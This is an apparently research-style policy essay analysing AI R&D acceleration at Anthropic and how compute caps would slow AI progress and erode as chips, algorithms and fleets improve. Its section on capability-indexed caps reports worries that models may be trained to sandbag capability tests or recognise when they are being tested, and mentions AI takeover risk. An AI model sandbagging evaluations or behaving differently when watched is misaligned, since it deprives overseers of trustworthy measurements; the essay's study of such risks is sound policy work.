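METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed outside evidence on how AI, labour and compute combine. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores on a general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the 1.9 estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

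METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

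*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a reason to think compute matters even if AI did most of the work. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Better models come from better software and more training compute. Training compute did not grow any faster, so software must have improved perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall rate. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress varies with the square root of labour, so labour must have become 4 to 9 times as productive. Ideas also get harder to find as a company uses up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold.

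On this reading, researchers who work ten times as fast have only doubled the rate of progress. Such steeply diminishing returns suggest that something other than labour is scarce. In her calculation, Cotra assumes that the scarce input is compute for experiments.

Tadepalli objects that METR ruled out training compute as the cause but not research compute. With Greenblatt's exponents and a constant price of computing, a company gets the best value from its budget by raising compute for experiments in proportion to labour. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, the company also runs K times as many experiments, and progress rises by

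K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

AI labour then accounts for 55% of the combined effect and the extra experiments for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI labour and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% for other causes. If Tadepalli is right, Cotra's figure of 10 is also too high, because a company that doubles its research compute needs only twice the labour to double its software progress.

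The weakest assumption is the constant price. A company can get more research compute only by finding more chips or by taking them from training and customers, and both may become more expensive as it adds more. But by Tadepalli's calculation, the cost of extra compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling before 80% of the credit could go to AI. Another possibility is that Anthropic was slow to adjust. For AI's share to reach 80%, the company would have to have made less than a third of the ideal increase after a year, which Tadepalli finds very hard to believe of a business that constantly worries about how to allocate its chips.

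Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This fourfold annual growth cannot by itself explain why progress sped up, because spending was already growing at about that rate beforehand. Tadepalli's explanation works only if research compute in particular grew faster than before. Anthropic could have moved chips to research from other work, but we can't tell from total spending whether it did. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that the company dropped the exercise midway.

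Part of the dispute may be about how to assign credit. METR may have credited AI with the effect of the extra experiments because Anthropic would not have wanted them without AI. A regulator, however, needs to know what would have happened without the extra compute. If Anthropic's rate of progress doubled and the extra experiments contributed 36% of the gain, they account for a factor of about 1.3 (2^0.36). With research compute on its old path, progress would still have accelerated by a factor of nearly 1.6, so a cap would have removed a large part of the acceleration but not most of it.

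### The effect of a tenfold cut

The AI Futures Project estimates that a company's AI progress would be about 6 times slower (80% interval 3.5 to 8) if it lost 90% of its research compute during takeoff, the period in which AI increasingly drives its own improvement. The estimate comes from a model simple enough to derive by hand.

Let E be the effective compute behind the company's best model, S the efficiency of its software, and T the FLOP it spends on training each year. Each year's training adds T × S to E, so capability grows at the rate

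g = T × S / E

In the AI Futures Project's version, a discovery helps only the training that comes after it. The usual method instead multiplies all the computation a company has ever used for training by today's efficiency, and it handles a sudden cut badly. If the accumulated total is reduced tenfold, the company appears to lose models it still has. If the total is left alone, every new algorithm appears to improve training runs that finished years ago, and the cut seems to do very little.

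Software improves through research effort R, but each improvement makes the next one harder:

growth rate of S = R / S^β

The higher β is, the faster ideas get harder to find. Suppose the company's compute falls k-fold, which reduces its research effort r-fold. The derivation takes four steps.

1. On the day of the cut, T falls k-fold while S and E stay the same. Capability therefore grows k times more slowly at first.
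2. Software still improves faster than capability, so S/E rises and g partly recovers. It stops recovering when capability and software grow at the same rate, which means that T × S / E = R / S^β, or S^(1+β) = R × E / T.
3. Compare the company with an identical one that kept its compute, at the moment when each reaches the same capability E. The company with less compute has (k/r)^(1/(1+β)) times as much software efficiency, since it had to get there with better algorithms instead of more computation.
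4. Its training compute is k times smaller and its software better by that factor. Dividing one by the other gives the slowdown:

N = (r × k^β)^(1/(1+β))

The formula gives sensible results at the extremes. If ideas get harder to find very quickly, β is very large and N approaches k. Better software can then hardly make up for the missing computation, so a tenfold cut makes progress about ten times slower. If ideas don't get harder to find, β is 0 and N equals r, so progress slows only as much as research effort does.

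An example between the extremes has k = 10, r = 2.8 and β = 1. Greenblatt's formula gives this value of r when experiments fall tenfold and labour stays the same (10^0.45). The slowdown is the square root of 28, or about 5.3. To reach any given capability, the company needs software 1.9 times as efficient as it would have needed with all its compute.

The recovery in the second step takes time, so a cap that lasted only a year or two would slow progress more, while it lasted, than the formula suggests. If software efficiency would otherwise have grown tenfold a year, solving the equations for the same example gives a slowdown of 10 at first, about 7 after one year and about 6 after two.

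The AI Futures Project ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and the slowdown varied little with how capable AI was when the cut happened. It was somewhat smaller, about 5, for a cut two years before AI could fully automate coding. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. The estimate of how experiment compute affects research is also weak, because the project based it on a poll of AI researchers.

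The result also depends on how much the cut reduces research labour. Suppose agents do all the research and lose nine-tenths of their chips along with the experiments. Research effort then falls tenfold under Greenblatt's formula, and N is 10 whatever β is. With β = 1, the project's median of 6 implies that effort falls only about 3.6-fold. The fall is smaller in the project's model because experiments become the main limit during takeoff, and a company with abundant AI researchers can lose many of them without much harm.

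Both companies in the comparison have frozen compute and labour, one at the old level and the other at a tenth of it, so a company that would otherwise have kept buying chips would lose more than the sixfold figure suggests. The model also treats all training as one continuous run, so the slowed company never has to train a new model from scratch on fewer chips, which could take a long time. On the other hand, it assumes the company cuts experiments, agents and training equally, whereas a real company would look for a better way to divide its compute among them.

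### From a slowdown to a delay

As a rule of thumb, a fivefold cut in compute slows progress by a factor of about 2 if people do the research and about 3.5 if AI does. Both figures roughly match the formulas. Greenblatt's exponent gives a slowdown of 5^0.45, or about 2.1, when experiments shrink and human labour stays the same. A sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut corresponds to an exponent of 0.78, and 5^0.78 is 3.5. But the human figure may be too low because it leaves out the effect of smaller training runs. With k = 5, r = 2.1 and β = 1, the full formula gives 3.2.

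Losing compute slows automated research more than human research because the agents run on the chips that the cap takes away. Parrack likewise expects America's ninefold lead over China in AI compute to turn increasingly into a lead in research speed as AI improves.

A 15% share cap cuts the illustrative firm's research compute by a factor of 4.3. Under the same two exponents, research slows by a factor of about 1.9 with human researchers and 3.1 with automated ones. If the fleet would otherwise have stayed the same size, work that takes six months at full speed would take 11 months in the first case and 19 in the second.

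Larsen and Dean estimate that such a cap would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year if the cap starts in January 2027. At these slowdowns, a one-year delay implies that the explosion would have been about 6 to 13 months away at full speed. They call the estimate rough and say they are not very confident in any detail of their proposal. They also think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to put a more durable policy in place, such as MIRI's international agreement.

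Fleet growth provides a separate check on the estimate and suggests that a share cap could not cause a much longer delay. If the illustrative firm's fleet quadruples every year, 15% of it will equal today's 650,000 research chips after about 13 months. From then on, the firm has at least as much research compute as it would have had 13 months earlier without the cap, and it starts with better software. The cap can therefore never delay the firm by more than 13 months, however long it lasts. If the fleet only doubled each year, the limit would be about 25 months. A cap fixed in FLOP or H100-equivalents has no such limit, because the allowance does not grow with the firm.

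The delay from a compute cut of a given size depends mainly on how much work remains when the cut begins. One person used the AI Futures Project's software model to simulate a 90% cut in the leading developer's present and future compute, combined with an attack on the chip supply chain. In the model, an early cut delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years, but a cut shortly before the developer would have finished training it caused a delay of only about six months.

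## How fast do better chips and algorithms weaken a fixed cap?

A fixed cap stays the same while chips and algorithms improve and developers add hardware. These changes happen at different speeds and affect different caps, so two caps that cut research equally on the first day can cut it by very different amounts a year later.

### Better chips

*The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) gives a trend of about 35% a year in performance per chip. Nvidia's best chips have improved faster. Epoch AI reports that the GB300, released in 2025, delivers roughly 200 times the performance of 2016's P100, a gain of about 80% a year. A developer under a cap on chip numbers should expect growth closer to the higher figure, because it would want the fastest chips it could find, almost regardless of price.

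Computing per watt grows by about 40% a year, according to Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. Those data stop before Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the GB200, but newer evidence suggests a similar or slightly lower rate. The growth of OpenAI's fleet in 2024 and 2025 implies that computing per watt rose by about a third each year.

Computing per dollar has grown fastest of the broad trends. Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation (90% interval 36% to 66%). Performance per dollar hardly moved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. A spending cap set in 2023 would therefore have been almost as tight in mid-2024 as when it was set.

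The table shows how long these trends would take to offset a cap that halves a developer's computing capacity, and how much more computing the same cap would allow after five years.

| Unit of the cap | Yearly gain | Time to cancel a halving | Computing allowed after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, general trend | 35% | 28 months | 4.5 times as much |
| Chips, Nvidia's best | 80% | 14 months | 19 times as much |
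| Watts | 40% | 25 months | 5.4 times as much |
| Money | 49% | 21 months | 7.3 times as much |
| H100-equivalents or FLOP/s | None | Never | The same |
| FLOP | None | Never | The same |

A developer's fleet would lag behind these figures at first because the trends describe new chips, and replacing old ones takes time and money. The lag delays the cap's weakening but does not reduce its yearly rate for long, since each year's replacement chips are better than the previous year's.

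The money row assumes that rents follow the price of hardware, but they don't always. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% that year because supply was tight. That increase would have made a cap on rental spending stricter. A cap on what a developer spends on new hardware each year would weaken over time, because the developer would keep its old chips and its fleet would grow even if chips never improved.

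Faster chip arithmetic doesn't weaken a cap set in H100-equivalents, but other chip improvements still can. Li found that the number of agents per H100-equivalent grew 1.8-fold in a year. If that rate continued, it would cancel a halving of a firm's AI workforce in about 15 months. However, one year is too short to establish a trend, and part of the gain came from a change in which chips people were buying.

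Faster hardware makes a FLOP allowance cheaper and quicker to use up, but it does not make the allowance any bigger.

### Better algorithms

Better algorithms loosen a cap in any unit, and they have been improving much faster than chips.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. They started by combining 1,324 scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F in this way:

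C = k × ln F + b

The slope k is the gain from using more computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe, so better algorithms could not explain the differences. The average k across three families of Llama models was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match a year's improvement in b through computation alone, a developer would need exp(0.297 / 0.168) times as much computation, or about six times as much.

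At this rate, 10^27 FLOP would achieve after two years what took 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP at the start. Better algorithms would make up for a halving of training compute in less than 5 months, and for a tenfold cut in about 15 months.

The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because k is uncertain. Each Llama family contains only four models, and a slightly smaller k produces a much larger estimate. The estimated gain is fourfold a year based on the Llama 2 models and twentyfold based on the Llama 3.1 models. With statistical error included, it ranges from no gain to fiftyfold a year.

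How much this erosion matters also depends on the cap's purpose. If a government wants to keep models below some dangerous level of capability, a sixfold gain every year soon makes a fixed limit ineffective. But if it wants to slow developers down relative to how fast they would move without a cap, a fixed limit gets tighter over time. The compute used in frontier training runs has been growing 4- to 5-fold a year. If a cap stopped a developer's runs from growing, the gap between the compute it used and what it would have used without the cap would widen by that factor every year, even as its models improved.

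In the same data, the best models gained 0.55 points of capability a year, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate that the gain would be around 0.3 points a year if training compute were held constant. An improvement of that size would then take about 22 months instead of 12. So freezing the size of training runs would cut the recent rate of progress by a little less than half, provided algorithms kept improving at the same speed.

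### Why the estimates disagree

Barnett finds published estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. They differ partly because they compare different models. The sixfold figure is based on the most capable models, which are often also the largest. When Ho and colleagues instead track the models with the best algorithms at each date, whatever their size, they get about ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40. The ninefold figure may be the better guide to a training-run cap, because developers who cannot build larger models have to compete on algorithms.

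Estimates also differ because some algorithms help more at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. In his hypothetical numbers, the design saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. An analyst who measures the gain after training runs have grown will report the larger figure, but a developer whose runs stayed small would not have gained that much.

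Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies and suspects that the companies' method inflates them somewhat. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It calculates that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, and reports a 3.3-fold efficiency gain. To find the gain at constant compute, it should instead use the 2026 algorithms to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold. Davidson thinks the two measures differ little in practice, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months and training runs do not grow much in that time. No company has published the data needed to check this.

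Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for this effect, so they assumed that algorithms improve equally fast at every scale. If Davidson is right about the direction of the error, the sixfold figure is somewhat too high for a cap that keeps training runs at a fixed size. It could be much too high for a very low cap, such as the 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft agreement.

Whether better chip utilisation counts as algorithmic progress matters under a cap on chips or chip-hours, because better utilisation lets a developer do more computation within the cap. Engineers have to work hard to keep chips busy as they get faster, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that this work hardly shows in the usual figures. If utilisation stays constant while models grow, an outsider sees rapid growth in compute and no progress in software.

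Other gains come from outside the training run. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which does much better on tests when it can use tools such as a web browser. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, likewise gets much of its ability from the software around the model. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, which a developer under a training-run cap would have a strong reason to build if the rules allowed it.

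Progress is also not steady. In the same study, the capability of the best models began to rise almost twice as fast in about April 2024, some months before reasoning models appeared. However, the test that found this change also detects many changes in artificial data that contains none. Still, reasoning training shows how abruptly the relation between FLOP and capability can shift. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. A cap designed for a steady yearly gain would have been wrong for that period.

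### A training-run cap at 10^26 FLOP

A limit of 10^26 FLOP would already be loose, since most of 2026's Claude models fall below it, according to the figure Kaplan disclosed. Anthropic has since confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said some models took far less and that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

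When Anthropic supported SB 53, a California transparency law for large developers, it called the law's 10^26 FLOP threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. At a rate of sixfold a year, this tenfold reduction offsets about 15 months of progress, so even the lower threshold would not stay suitable for long.

The same report says that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors do. A lower reporting threshold would therefore affect Anthropic more than most developers, bringing more of its models under the rules. A cap on training runs would have the opposite effect, favoring the developer with the best algorithms. If one company needs 5 × 10^25 FLOP for a model and another needs 2 × 10^26 for an equally good one, a limit of 10^26 stops only the second. In a race towards automated research, the developer with the best algorithms may be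 the one a regulator most wants to slow.

A cap at 10^26 FLOP would still have blocked some models. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that methods Anthropic has developed since then achieve the same capability with about a third of the compute. If both guesses are right, the cap would have blocked Fable 5.0 when Anthropic trained it but would now allow an equally capable model. Nesov is an outsider, however, and had previously overestimated the compute behind a smaller Claude model by a factor of about four.

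### Growing fleets

Adding hardware loosens only a share cap, and how soon depends on how fast the fleet grows. The 15% cap cuts the illustrative firm's research compute by a factor of 4.33. If the fleet grows g-fold a year, the time in years until the firm recovers its original research compute is

t = ln 4.33 / ln g

If the firm's compute triples every year, t is 1.33 years, or 16 months. By then the firm has 4.33 million H100-equivalents and uses 650,000 of them for research, the same number as before the cap.

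| Yearly growth | Where the figure comes from | Time until research compute recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | OpenAI's compute in 2024 and 2025 | 13 months |
| 3.3-fold | World stock of AI compute since 2022 | 15 months |
| 3-fold | World stock of AI compute in 2025 | 16 months |
| 2.5-fold | New AI compute sold per quarter since 2024 | 19 months |

The 3.3-fold figure comes from *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, by Emberson. The lowest figure, 2.5-fold, comes from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, and describes growth in sales rather than in the total stock. It is still a reasonable guide to the next few years. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too, because older chips will become a negligible part of it.

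The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. If each dollar also buys 49% more performance each year, the new capacity they add grows about 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49). Better chips thus loosen a share cap indirectly, by making a bigger fleet affordable.

The leading developers have been growing faster than the industry. OpenAI expects its data centres to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 GW, its power will grow 2.5-fold a year. If each watt also does a third more computing every year, OpenAI's compute will grow about 3.3-fold a year, and research under a 15% cap would recover in 15 months.

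Such growth can't last forever. Epoch AI imagines that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their fleets every year while the world total triples. They would have about 80% of it within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the whole industry, and sustaining fourfold growth would mean more than doubling annual investment that is already close to $1 trillion. A share cap that begins in the 2030s might therefore last longer than one that begins in 2027. The cap might also slow growth if developers are buying chips mainly for research and cannot find enough customers to fill the other 85%.

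### How a cap affects its own erosion

A cap on all research compute slows the algorithmic progress that weakens it. Suppose it slows software progress threefold, roughly what the earlier rule of thumb gives for a 15% cap once AI does the research. A sixfold yearly gain corresponds to a continuous growth rate of ln 6, or 1.79. A third of that is 0.60, and e^0.60 is about 1.8. Algorithms then become 1.8 times as efficient each year instead of six times, and a fixed allowance of 10^27 FLOP is equivalent to the following amounts of compute used with the original algorithms.

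| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 6.0 × 10^27 | 3.6 × 10^28 | 2.2 × 10^29 |
| 1.8-fold | 1.8 × 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^27 | 6.0 × 10^27 |

With people still doing the research, the same cut would slow it only about 1.9-fold, and the yearly gain would be 2.6-fold.

A training-run cap provides little of this protection. If final runs take a tenth of research compute, a developer can move that tenth to experiments. This gives it 11% more compute for experiments, which under Greenblatt's formula speeds up software progress by about 5% and raises the yearly gain from 6-fold to 6.5-fold, so the cap would weaken slightly faster. The cap would also make scale-dependent ideas harder to find, which could cancel this speedup but is unlikely to slow progress by anything close to threefold.

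A share cap slows research most at the start, and the effect fades as the fleet grows. If the illustrative firm's holdings triple every year, its software progress starts at about a third of the old speed and returns to full speed after 16 months, averaging about 60% over that time. The firm would then have as much research compute as before the cap, and its software would be about 4 times as efficient as at the start, compared with about 11 times without the cap.

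All this assumes that progress continues at a constant rate when compute stops growing. The sixfold gain comes from a period when developers were adding researchers and chips very quickly. If ideas get harder to find and research effort stays level, progress should slow further. In the model from the previous section with β = 1, level effort would make algorithms about 4.6 times as efficient in two years, rather than 36 times.

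But research effort may not stay constant, because better algorithms also produce better AI researchers on the same chips. Davidson describes a number r that determines whether progress speeds up or slows down: the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of everything that goes into the research. When r is above 1, each improvement adds more to research than the next improvement requires, so progress accelerates on a fixed stock of hardware. Davidson's chart of this case shows software improvement rising steeply 5 to 8 months after automation. When r is below 1, progress continues but slows.

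A fixed cap, such as a freeze on holdings, would erode more and more slowly if r is below 1, but faster every month if r is above 1, until the easy improvements ran out. If r is above 1, the yearly rates in this section would also be far too low. An inflated estimate of algorithmic progress also inflates r, so Davidson's correction for scale-dependent algorithms makes an r above 1 somewhat less likely, though he considers the correction too small to rule it out.

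### Progress from outside the cap

A capped developer can also use other people's discoveries. Suppose half of the illustrative firm's algorithmic progress comes from outside, through published papers, new employees or the study of competitors' models. If the cap makes only the firm's own half three times slower, its total growth rate falls from 1.79 to 1.19, and its algorithms become 3.3 times as efficient each year. If the cap slowed all of its progress that much, they would become only 1.8 times as efficient. The one-half share is my assumption, and I know of no good measurement of it.

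A cap on every leading American developer would cut off much of this supply. The AI Futures Project argues that the cap would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to imitate and worse algorithms to steal. But as the leaders slow down, a larger share of discoveries comes from universities, open-source projects and countries without a cap. American regulators could not control how quickly those discoveries weaken the American cap.

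Some algorithmic improvements from researchers outside the big companies would be of limited use, since those researchers mostly work at small scale and their gains may not hold at larger scale. A capped developer would have to repeat the tests at its own scale, using compute from its allowance.

### The closing window

For a government that wants to keep dangerous AI from existing at all, lowering the cap eventually stops being enough. Barnett argues that a limit on training compute works only while dangerous models need clusters large enough for governments to find and monitor, and while any model trained within the limit is safe. Better algorithms undermine both conditions. The government first has to keep lowering the limit, which forbids more and more harmless work. Later, a dangerous model can be trained on clusters so small that nobody is monitoring them. In the extreme case, one consumer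 graphics card would be enough, and Barnett thinks that governing AI through compute would then probably be infeasible.

How soon an unmonitored cluster could train a dangerous model depends on how fast algorithms improve. The largest cluster that MIRI's draft agreement leaves unmonitored can perform about 10^24 FLOP in two years. If training a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP with today's algorithms, they would have to become about a thousand times as efficient before that cluster could train it in the same period.

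| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until the gain reaches a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| 60-fold | 1.7 years |
| 6-fold | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | 6.3 years |
| 1.8-fold | 11.6 years |

The starting figure is hypothetical, because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model requires. With sixfold improvement a year, each extra factor of ten in the requirement adds about 15 months. The times in the table are also calculated as if algorithms improve as fast for small runs as for large ones. This is doubtful for the reasons Davidson gives, so the real times may be longer. But a developer could shorten them by linking several small clusters.

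Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. A government can in principle find and seize chips, but it can't make researchers forget a method. A dangerous model is almost as hard to get rid of. The largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and a country that deleted its copies couldn't prove to a rival that it had. Barnett recommends acting early because it may also be impossible to predict when the point of no return will come.

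Barnett concludes that a limit on training runs cannot hold for more than a few months without some restriction on research. The restriction could cover only work that makes AI more capable in general or easier to train across scattered clusters. Inspectors might interview the relatively few people able to advance the frontier. Interviews would fail if AI agents took over the research, whereas a cap on research compute would still restrict the agents. But that cap could still miss some advances, since many past innovations took very little computation to find.

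The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposal for pacing AI internationally, allows more algorithmic progress than Barnett would. As backslashN summarises it, the plan makes algorithmic discoveries public on the reasoning that governments would be monitoring every cluster big enough to use them. Development must therefore move fast enough to keep the monitored projects ahead of anything an unmonitored cluster can do. Anthropic's disclosure shortens the time available. If a frontier model takes 10^26 FLOP rather than 10^27, the gap in the table is a hundredfold rather than a thousandfold, and at sixfold a year it closes in 2.6 years instead of 3.9.

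## How can a cap be kept tight as technology improves?

A training-run cap weakens mainly because algorithms improve, and a share cap mainly because the fleet grows, so the two caps need different remedies. A regulator can change a cap's level over time or add a second rule.

| Remedy | Cap it suits best | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the limit on a schedule | Training-run cap | Nobody knows the right rate |
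| Adjust the limit to measured capability | Share cap or research budget | Tests are noisy and open to gaming |
| Tax research compute below the limit | Research budget | The tax bites less as research becomes more valuable |
| Restrict research into efficiency | Training-run cap | Much of that research needs few chips |
| Make new models wait before they help with research | Share cap | Experiments and older models escape it |

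### A falling limit

To hold capability steady while algorithms improve sixfold a year, a regulator has to divide a training-run cap by six every year, or cut it by about 14% a month. The table starts with a cap of 10^27 FLOP and shows what a developer would need to reach the cap in a 90-day run, assuming 40% utilisation and the same rent as earlier.

| Time | Limit (FLOP) | H100-equivalents needed | Rent |
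|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^27 | 320,000 | $1.4 billion |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^26 | 54,000 | $226 million |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^25 | 8,900 | $38 million |
| After four years | 7.7 × 10^23 | 250 | $1 million |

At first the limit affects only the few developers who can spend more than a billion dollars on one run. After two years it also affects start-ups and well-funded public laboratories, and after four years, small companies. Most of these newly affected developers would be far behind the frontier. The schedule is based on the leaders' algorithms, so a company whose methods were two years out of date would get only a thirty-sixth of the effective compute that the limit was meant to allow.

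Even a fixed limit catches more developers each year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP would grow from 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) found that a threshold tied to the largest run so far, such as a tenth of it, would catch a steadier 14 to 16 models a year until 2028. That suits a reporting rule, because the paperwork falls only on the leading developers. But the threshold rises as their runs grow, so it can't limit capability.

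How fast the limit should fall is also guesswork. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the limit should be 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP after two years, and if they improve 60-fold, it should be 2.8 × 10^23. Both rates are within the range of published estimates. Progress can also change speed after the schedule becomes law. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Bigger training runs may explain part of the change, so it doesn't directly measure algorithmic progress, but a schedule based on the older trend would probably have lowered the limit too slowly.

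A holdings cap is poorly suited to such steep cuts. A limit of 500,000 H100-equivalents would have to fall to 83,000 after one year and 14,000 after two, and the illustrative firm would have to sell chips or break leases to comply. Under a falling research budget, it could switch the chips to serving customers instead. A share cap's schedule has to offset fleet growth. If the firm's fleet triples every year, a 15% share must fall to 5% after one year and 1.7% after two to keep research at 150,000 H100-equivalents. Writing the 150,000 limit into the rule would be simpler.

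A regulator who wants to slow progress rather than stop it could let the cap rise, as long as it rises more slowly than compute would have grown without it. Calero prefers this to a pause. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the effect on AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In the model, algorithms improve through experiments, and the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute would have quadrupled every year and the cap lets it only double, the growth rate halves, and a time horizon that used to double every six months takes a year to double. However, the model assumes that there is no software-only take-off, so it is little use for judging the case that most worries supporters of pacing.

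### Tying the limit to measured capability

The AI Futures Project proposes measuring the rate of progress rather than forecasting it. Auditors would see test results for all of a company's models, including those it uses only internally, and the government would use the results to tighten or relax the minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research. The group suggests using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), perhaps with more weight on risky skills such as automating AI research, and with some private tests that developers can't prepare for.

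Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains how the index can compare two models that have never taken the same test. A statistical model estimates the capability C of every model and the difficulty D of every test together. In a typical model of this kind, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Models earn a high C by doing well on hard tests, and a test gets a high D when capable models do badly on it. When the best models approach full marks on an old test, harder tests can take over without a break in the scale.

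Suppose a government wants the frontier to rise by 7 points a year on the index, half the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since reasoning models appeared. With a 15% share cap, it rises by 10. Under the earlier rule of thumb for automated research, progress is proportional to research compute raised to the power 0.78, so the government would have to cut research compute by 37% to slow the rise from 10 points to 7. If the fleet stays the same size, that means lowering the share to about 9.5%.

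But the index is too noisy for frequent corrections. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. At 7 points a year, the frontier moves less than 2 points a quarter, so the regulator would need several models or most of a year to tell whether the share was right, which may be too long during a fast take-off. Calero suggests automatic circuit breakers, which tighten the cap when a measurement crosses a threshold, or a preset path that applies unless officials override it.

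Under a capability-indexed cap, companies would also have a reason to score badly. The AI Futures Project worries that they might train models to underperform on tests of AI research, which is called sandbagging. It thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving a model extra training on research tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's work for signs of sandbagging. Developers can already do the opposite, Epoch AI notes, by optimising for particular benchmarks so that a model looks better than it is. A company selling to customers under the cap would want high public scores and low official ones.

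Measurement may be difficult even if developers are honest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Scher adds that evaluators lack methods that work reliably on models that can tell when they are being tested. He would treat a surprising score as a reason to investigate, a much less demanding use than basing a legal limit on it.

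### Pre-training loss and Anthropic's alternatives

A limit on pre-training loss would tighten automatically as algorithms improve, because a developer with better algorithms reaches the limit with less compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers loss a better basis for pacing than compute for roughly this reason. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, expects new transformative abilities when OpenAI's measure of loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He proposes a limit that developers could pass once they had, for example, a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

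In his December 2026 reply, Kaplan welcomes the idea but lists three drawbacks. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives his figures. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

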